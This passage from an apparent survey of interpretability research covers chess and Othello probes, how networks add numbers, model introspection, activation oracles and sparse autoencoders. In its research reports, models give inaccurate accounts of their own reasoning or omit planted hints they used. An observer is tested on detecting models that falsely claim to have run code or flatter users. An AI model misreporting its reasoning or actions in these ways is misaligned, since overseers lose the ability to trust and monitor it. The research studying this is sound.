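The results also depend on the training games. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 80% of a set of 140,000 championship games. It predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, and their best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out that Vafa and colleagues' behavioural tests revealed an incoherent board in this network but not in the one trained on random games. The rules may be harder to learn from championship games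 because the players choose moves strategically, but this network also had far fewer games to learn from.

Cao and colleagues examined illegal moves in the network trained on random games. Linear probes on the activations distinguished legal moves from illegal ones. They also identified whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped no discs or was out of turn. A simpler method, which needed no labelled examples, measured only how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the network uses this information. The network was trained only on legal moves, so its activations may differ after an illegal move partly because the input is unfamiliar.

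### Chess ideas without names

All these probes test for something researchers can already describe. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used such probes on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Its activations contained many concepts from human chess, although it had never seen a human game.

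Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that human players lack. They started with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late in training.

AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that the search preferred with worse ones. They looked for a list of numbers, v, that satisfied this condition after every move:

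v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

z⁺ contains the network's activations in the preferred continuation, and z⁻ contains those in a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The condition therefore requires v to score the preferred continuation at least as high as the worse one. Among the lists that met all the conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero. A list of all zeros would meet the conditions as written, so a working version must require some minimum difference in score. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

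Each list was a candidate concept. For each one, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept only the concepts that could be taught this way, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Training on positions chosen for a concept helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

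They also required the concepts to be new to people. A concept passed if they could reconstruct its list of numbers better from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on grandmasters' games. This removed 27% of the remaining concepts. The test is indirect, because an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could also pass.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

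| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four afterwards.

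In another puzzle that illustrates the concept, White makes a quiet queen move and prepares to advance a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as improving one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but acknowledge that this may not fully capture it. The grandmaster could apply the concept to new positions, which is one test of understanding, but nobody could explain it briefly.

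The evidence that people learned the concepts is also weaker than the evidence that networks did. Schut and colleagues compared networks trained on a concept with networks trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the grandmasters may have learned something about AlphaZero's general style. Schut and colleagues also suggest that the early puzzles may have prompted the players to look for surprising moves, though they think this less likely for experts, who look for such moves anyway. Grandmasters may also have learned something even when they answered incorrectly. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), mentions that, according to their written comments, the grandmasters often considered AlphaZero's move but chose another.

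The 2023 version also tested whether directions found by this method could affect AlphaZero's play. When Schut and colleagues shifted the network's activations in the direction for a known strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that the method can find directions that affect play, although the test did not cover the new concepts.

### New words for machine concepts

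Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words will make it sound like something familiar. Been Kim, a member of the group, developed this idea with Hewitt and Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), where they argue that people should invent words for the concepts machines use.

They give the example of a unit that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. If people call it the "sentiment" unit, they may assume it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that it probably differs in ways they haven't discovered. Similarly, the labels "black" and "white" in Othello were close enough to the network's own distinction to be misleading.

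Hewitt and colleagues also think that words tend to settle at a useful level of detail. People rarely need a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and a word that applied to everything would convey no information. A good word can combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat".

Hewitt and colleagues showed how a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers, could learn such a word. They added one new word to the model and trained only its numbers. Each training example paired a request containing the new word with a better and a worse response.

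They trained three kinds of word for Gemma, one of Google's language models. One replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never produced the requested length when asked in ordinary English, but often did with the new word. Another was meant to elicit variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it usually chose 5 or 7, and 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. The new word raised that chance substantially.

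Unlike these two words, which conveyed human ideas to the model, the third was meant to convey one of the model's ideas to people. Gemma scored its own responses out of five, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for "good" on the responses it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for "extremely good" responses in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" responses. Asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among its lowest-scored responses.

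Hewitt and colleagues accept that longer descriptions in ordinary language may always be possible but think they would be too cumbersome to use. They also reject the idea that larger models will come to share all our concepts, because a model that can do things people can't is likely to have concepts that people lack.

A more serious problem is that a new word may only label a pattern nobody understands. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without knowing what it means. Benson-Tilsen's "J-trees" are an extreme case, since nobody can tell from the name how the alien data structure works. The experiments with Gemma don't remove this worry, because the researchers already knew what they meant by length and variety, and they learned what Gemma treats as "good" by reading its responses and scores.

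The word did make it easier to produce such responses, and people could also use it to investigate further. Hewitt and colleagues suggest asking for a response that is "good" in the model's sense but short. If the model's standard differs from the human one mainly in favouring length, people should like the result too. Similarly, a name for AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre would let grandmasters discuss it and compare it with other ideas, but a player who had heard only the name would still need the puzzles to learn when to play the manoeuvre.

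## How neural networks add numbers, and how a language model says it adds

A network that learns to add from examples doesn't have to carry digits like a pocket calculator. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where 100 + 20 = 7, and worked out its method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

### Adding with angles

A 12-hour clock works the same way. Five hours after 9 o'clock, it is 2 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding these angles gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

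The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle for one step, which is 30 degrees on the clock. For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity then gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

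To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c by cos(w(a + b − c)). On the clock, the correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

On a single circle of 113 numbers, the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles at once, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. On the first circle, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps make almost exactly one turn. On the second, the same answer is nearly opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one scores about 1.4.

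Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It eventually got nearly all the others right, so it had learned more than a list of sums. But nobody could have found the angles from its answers.

The raw activations gave stronger clues. A single value meant little, but when Nanda and colleagues plotted one unit's activation for every pair of inputs, they saw regular waves. They then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. This analysis required knowing the technique and the trigonometry, but the data suggested both much more clearly than the layout of a hash table suggests hashing. The network's representation of its inputs contained six main frequencies, and later layers seemed to use only five of them.

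Several interventions supported the description. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five cut the prediction error by 70%.

For most of the first 10,000 rounds of training, the network answered all its training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. It then improved abruptly, which made it look as if it had learned the method suddenly. Once Nanda and colleagues knew from the description which frequencies to measure, they could see that the angle method had been forming gradually since about round 1,400. The abrupt improvement came when training removed the memorised answers.

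### A different method with the same answers

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found another method in similar networks that add modulo 59. Some of the networks used the method above, which the paper calls the clock. Others, whose attention layer always gave both inputs equal weight, also placed the numbers on a circle but then took the midpoint between the two.

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies on the line from 1 to 7. The midpoints of 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock lie on the same line. Each sum has its own line through the centre, and the lines divide the circle like a pizza. The network finds the sum by computing which line the midpoint is on.

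This method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause problems. The networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 33% of the time and three circles gave it 91%.

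Clock and pizza networks can both reach perfect accuracy, but they score the possible answers differently. A pizza network gives the right answer a lower score when the inputs are far apart on its circles. These scores are outputs, so the two kinds of network can be distinguished by their behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of a pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75%.

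Many of their networks used neither method. Of those with two to four layers, only 6% to 12% arranged the numbers in clean circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Even if that is right, predicting which sums will be difficult for a pizza network still requires the more detailed description.

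### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn addition as part of learning from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights each. The models correctly answered between 77% and 98% of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave one of the models, GPT-J, the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to its activations. They found strong waves that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the activations also contained a part that grew steadily with the number. They added a wave that repeats every 100 numbers, partly because it was strong and partly because people count in tens. They could then describe each number a using nine quantities:

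a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a screw thread. On the circle for T = 10, the number 36 is in the same place as 6, 16 and 26, but the line separates the four numbers by size.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses a helix that represents numbers when it adds. It gave the model a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's activations with those the helix predicts for the original number. If the helix contains the information used for addition, the original answer should become more likely. Copying the real activations raised that answer's score by 8.3, compared with 7.2 for the helix and 6.1 for a general statistical summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

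The helix did worse than the general summary on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so GPT-J probably also represents numbers in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention mostly brings the two helices together in layers 9 to 14, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and the remaining layers turn that helix into an answer. They think the model combines the helices using the same identities as the clock method, but they could not isolate this step. Other researchers have argued that these models use many separate rules of thumb rather than one algorithm.

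### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main paths. One estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

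Individual units in a language model often take part in many unrelated tasks, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The resulting graph had too many connections to read, so they removed the weaker ones and grouped similar features by hand. To label the features involved in addition, they plotted which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each one.

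The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues checked its predictions by changing activations in Claude itself. One test used an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active just before Claude gave the year. When they replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", Claude predicted 1998. The rest of the model therefore responds to this feature even when the text contains no written sum.

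Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what information moves from one part of a text to another, but not why the attention layers move it. The substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly, and the graph includes the differences as error terms that nobody can interpret. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

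The two paths fit the helix fairly well, since its circle for T = 10 records the last digit and its line records the rough size. But the studies used different models, and neither method directly checked the other.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

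The graph is incomplete, so the evidence that Claude used the two paths is stronger than the evidence that it did nothing like carrying. But nothing suggests that Claude based its explanation on the calculation it had just done.

### When a model's report depends on its state

A model's description of itself is behaviour, like its other outputs. It is useful evidence about an internal state only if it depends on that state. Benson-Tilsen recommends introspection as a way to study minds. With language models, researchers can test how reliable introspection is by changing the internal state and checking whether the model's description changes too.

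Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by injecting concepts. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for "dust". He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

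A trial counted as a success if the model reported detecting a thought and then identified the concept. The report had to come first because, once the model had mentioned the concept, it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported a thought.

Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make the model more likely to say yes. They did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions. In another version, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

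Most trials failed, however. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Even successful reports often included details that the experiment could not test, such as how the thought felt.

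Another experiment shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into Claude's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on those earlier activations, which Lindsey had altered.

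Noticing an injection is also easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested the open models Qwen and Llama. In 30 and 50 trials without an injection, neither model reported one. But when Qwen detected an injection and named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Someone relying on these reports would learn that something had changed but could easily misidentify the change.

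Models may be noticing only that something is odd. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), other researchers found that models that detect injections can't reliably tell them from matching changes to the text they read. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. Adding a document about introspection lowered one Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a Qwen model did better.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the model has to identify which position in a text the researchers altered, or answer "none". Every trial has a known right answer, so the researchers don't have to interpret free-form descriptions.

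### Comparing self-reports with an outsider's guess

A model may not need special access to its own internal states to report on itself correctly. For example, models can sometimes tell how high their temperature was set, which controls how randomly they choose words. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that another model can infer the temperature just as well from the same text.

A fair test therefore gives an outsider the same evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such comparisons with different results. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements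 did.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tried to improve self-reports through training. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. They based the correct answers on the assistant's actual behaviour. For instance, they secretly told the assistant to talk like a pirate and trained the observer to recognise this trait from the reply.

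They then tested the observer on kinds of misconduct that were not in its training data, such as claiming to have run code or changing an ethical judgement to please the user. In the table, 0.5 is the score for guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the judgement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
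| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The researchers conclude that access to the model's internal state helps. The last two rows support this, but both of these models also did worse than an outside model without the training, so the training may have suited them badly. When the judges reasoned before answering, the observer lost its lead and did about as well as GLM-5.3, an outside model that saw only the conversation. These questions are also about conduct, and a model that can report having lied about running code might still be unable to say how it adds.

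The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states on some tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes one sign of this access, which is that a model needs fewer examples to learn to explain itself than to explain another model.

### Putting activations into words

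Researchers can also train one model to describe another's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained copies of four language models on about a million examples to take in activations and answer questions about them. Unlike a probe, an oracle isn't limited to one chosen variable.

That flexibility makes its answers harder to check. If an oracle's output describes the model as processing a recipe, that description may come from traces of the recipe's text in the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared such descriptions with those a model could produce from the original text alone. On some of the tasks from earlier research, the activations added nothing.

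Other answers are too vague to be right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions a safety test in which about half the free-text answers were this vague. An oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the concept is absent, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles can fail to detect particular concepts. In the tests of misconduct above, an activation oracle averaged 0.796, only slightly better than asking the assistant.

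Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents a way to train such a system without knowing the right answers. One copy of Claude describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. But the words might not mean the same thing to the second copy as to a human reader.

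The method has still been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data that caused this. They could then examine the data itself without having to trust the descriptions.

Often there is nothing comparable to check a description against. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is implausible, but the paper does not call it false, because the network might have represented something about dogs.

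### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude described carrying the 1 only after it had answered, so the description can't have helped produce the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can help, because a model reads its own text as it continues. If Claude had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", later steps could have used the 1, and the carry might then have been one of the system's own distinctions. An investigator could test this by changing the written 1 to a 2 and seeing whether the answer changes from 95 to 105.

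Written reasoning can also leave out things that affected the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in their questions. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any written reasoning.

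## Dictionaries of features for language models

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude's addition using 30 million features from a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry should correspond to a feature, a property that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. Researchers disagree about whether the entries show how the network works or only summarise its activations.

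### Three topics in two units

Single units are hard to read partly because a layer can represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. For example, a layer with two units could represent three topics like this:

| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If unit 1 is at −0.5, the text could be about football or law. The two units together show which, provided the text has only one topic. A text about both cooking and football gives 0.5 and 0.87, the exact opposite of the values for law. The scheme therefore works only for properties that rarely occur together.

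Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe the simplest kind of sparse autoencoder with two equations:

f = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

â = Df + b

Here a is the list of activations and f gives the strength of each dictionary entry. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the entries, each a direction of length 1, and â is the reconstruction of the activations. Training adjusts D, E, b and c to make this loss small on average:

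‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the active entries, with weight λ.

Suppose D contains the three topics in the table, E measures the activations along the same three directions, and b and c are zero. A text strongly about football gives a = (−1, 1.73), twice the values in the table. The measurements are −1 for cooking, 2 for football and −1 for law, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The reconstruction is perfect, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is just the penalty, 0.2. A football strength of 1.95 would give a lower loss, 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975, so training with this kind of penalty makes an autoencoder slightly underestimate the strengths of its features. A common alternative has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries.

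To find out what an entry represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly. They don't have to choose the features in advance, as they would when training a probe.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025 Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, argued that this method tends to find "features of the activations" and may miss "features of the model". Features of the activations compactly describe the statistics of the numbers at one layer, while features of the model are the ones its later calculations use, and so are close to the system's own distinctions. Chughtai and Bushnaq gave several reasons why the two can differ.

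Activations can contain patterns from the data that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network only adds two numbers, x and y, and y happens to equal x² in every input. Its activations will lie on a curve because its inputs do, and an autoencoder may learn many dictionary entries for different parts of the curve. But the network would add x and y in the same way if they were unrelated. Ordinary text reflects far more about the world than a network of limited size can learn to use, so a language model's activations probably contain many patterns that the model doesn't use.

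Even if the network does use a curve, an autoencoder may divide it differently than the network does. An autoencoder with 500 entries might cut the curve into 500 short segments, while later layers respond to only 100 directions, several of them concentrated in one crucial stretch. The activations do not indicate which stretch is crucial.

The penalty can also hide how a network combines features. Suppose a network represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder could describe a red square with a "red" entry and a "square" entry, or with a single "red square" entry. If the red and square directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, their sum has strength √2, about 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is 2λ for the separate entries and 1.41λ for the combined one, so training favours entries for the four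 combinations. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that the network need not use the description with the fewest active entries, so an autoencoder trained on one layer can't show which description the network uses. They don't claim that autoencoders always learn combinations.

Finally, a network's activations include by-products of its calculations. A layer can approximate x² with units that start to rise at different values of x. If x is 3, units that start at 0, 1 and 2 have activations of 3, 2 and 1, and the next layer can calculate 3 + (2 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 9. The next layer uses only this weighted total, but training an autoencoder on the three activations does not specifically favour that total. In a large network, thousands of such calculations may share the same units, so an autoencoder might find many entries that seem to relate to a task but have no clear role in it.

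### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Bushnaq has also questioned whether a layer has only one correct dictionary. He imagines a language model that represents each of a thousand animals as a combination of fifty attributes, such as furriness and size. Some of the model's circuits, groups of weights that do a job together, respond to particular animals, for instance to recall facts about elephants. Others respond to attributes, and one of these might connect furriness with allergies. The model might also use the same direction to represent the size of animals, houses and economies.

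With just two attributes, a rabbit might have 0.8 for furriness and −0.6 for size. A circuit that recognises rabbits can calculate 0.8 × furriness − 0.6 × size, which is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 for a rabbit. The allergy circuit uses only the furriness value. In a dictionary of attributes, the allergy circuit needs one connection and the rabbit circuit needs two, or fifty in Bushnaq's full example. In a dictionary of animals, the rabbit circuit needs one connection, but the allergy circuit needs one for every animal with some furriness, possibly nearly a thousand.

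A dictionary that contains both sets doesn't solve the problem. If "rabbit", "furriness" and "size" all had their proper strengths, they would add up to 1.6 for furriness and −1.2 for size, twice the actual activations. Halving all the strengths corrects the totals, but then no entry has the value that a circuit uses, and every circuit needs connections to both sets.

One reader objected that the attributes are the real features, since this model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that describing everything by attributes makes the animal circuits very hard to understand, just as using single units does. The model can also still recognise an elephant marked as tiny, because changing one attribute has little effect along the elephant direction. In fifty dimensions, that direction typically overlaps with any one attribute by only about 1/√50, or 0.14.

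Another reader imagined that further training adds a new attribute, such as how many points an animal's name scores in Scrabble. Newer circuits might then include this attribute when they recognise an elephant, while older circuits ignore it. Bushnaq agreed that a method would be bad if it treated the two versions of "elephant" as one feature.

The example is hypothetical, but he sees little reason for all of a language model's circuits to share one set of terms. If they don't, even a single layer can have several sets of distinctions that other parts of the system use.

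### Testing the dictionaries

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found curves in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Both models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. A circle needs two dimensions, but the penalty on active entries discourages an autoencoder from using two entries to describe each day. Instead, it tends to learn many entries that point to different parts of the circle.

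Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder entries with similar directions, removed all the others from the reconstruction, and plotted what was left. The plots revealed the circles, which no single entry showed. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B then indicated that the models use such circles to calculate with days and months.

A dictionary can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For each entry in a sample, a language model wrote a description from texts that activated the entry. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in texts activated the entry.

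In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and both were well above those for a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Another group, working on chess, had found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may differ because its concepts already occur rarely and separately in the text.

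A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern, and an entry that responds to one word is easy to describe. A good description score therefore shows that an entry has a recognisable pattern, but not that the pattern came from training. Entries in random models mostly responded to one word or a few, while entries in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with random networks, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

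The size of a dictionary also affects what it contains. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested this with transcoders, which use a sparse dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input. When they increased the dictionaries from about 4,000 entries to 32,000, the number of entries in use grew almost in proportion. Further analysis indicated that the larger dictionaries mostly split features into narrower ones rather than finding new ones. If a larger dictionary keeps dividing the same features, its entries can't all be the network's basic distinctions. Chughtai and Bushnaq mention that an autoencoder's entries also depend heavily on the texts it is trained on.

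Reconstructions also leave out information that the network needs. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million entries for one layer of GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the layer's activations, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

Makelov and colleagues compared autoencoders with dictionaries built from known features. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the model detects the repeated name and copies the other one. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each sentence by the correct answer, the repeated name and which of the two names came first. To make the dictionary entry for "the answer is Mary", they averaged the activations over all sentences with that answer and subtracted the average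 over all sentences.

These supervised dictionaries preserved the model's performance and let the researchers change one attribute without disturbing the others. Some autoencoders trained only on sentences of this type did about as well at changing attributes. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text also contained interpretable entries for the task but did less well. An autoencoder sometimes spread what seemed to be one concept over many entries.

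This is good evidence that autoencoders can recover useful features, because the researchers already knew a lot about what the network used. But they needed that knowledge to choose the attributes, a choice they call crucial, and nobody has a similar list of attributes for most of what language models do.

### How much a mismatch matters

Several readers of Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument thought an imperfect dictionary could still be very useful. One pointed out that if an autoencoder finds "red square" and "red circle" when the model uses "red", researchers have still learned that the model represents red things, and they can add up the effects of both entries to see what "red" does. On this view, researchers have to translate the model's own language, so descriptions at different levels of detail can all help.

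The same reader suggested checking how each entry affects later layers and the output. This would expose any pattern that comes from the data but that the network ignores. Other readers recommended intervening on the features.

One author replied that these defences also apply to single units. Units describe the activations perfectly, and in principle someone could work out the model's features from them by studying what happens later in the model. But working out the features is the whole task, and an autoencoder was supposed to make it easier. Interventions can't always show that a direction is one of the model's features, because a direction that only roughly matches a feature will also affect the model's behaviour.

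The reply shows that a dictionary needs evidence from outside the layer, but it understates the advantage of a dictionary over a list of units. An entry that responds to news organisations gives an investigator something definite to test, which the value of a single unit usually doesn't. Chughtai and Bushnaq themselves said they had no conclusive argument against studying activations and had chosen not to call the approach doomed.

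### Splitting up the weights

Methods that account for later effects partly address this problem. Transcoders must describe what a layer does as well as what it receives. Researchers can also train an autoencoder to preserve the model's final output instead of one layer's activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq consider both methods improvements, but acknowledge that both can have similar problems. For instance, if a layer only rotates a curve that the network doesn't use, a transcoder can still learn a separate entry for each segment of the curve.

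The weights determine everything the network does with its inputs, so another approach is to divide them up directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible. The method required too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical one. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used its successor, VPD, to decompose a small language model.

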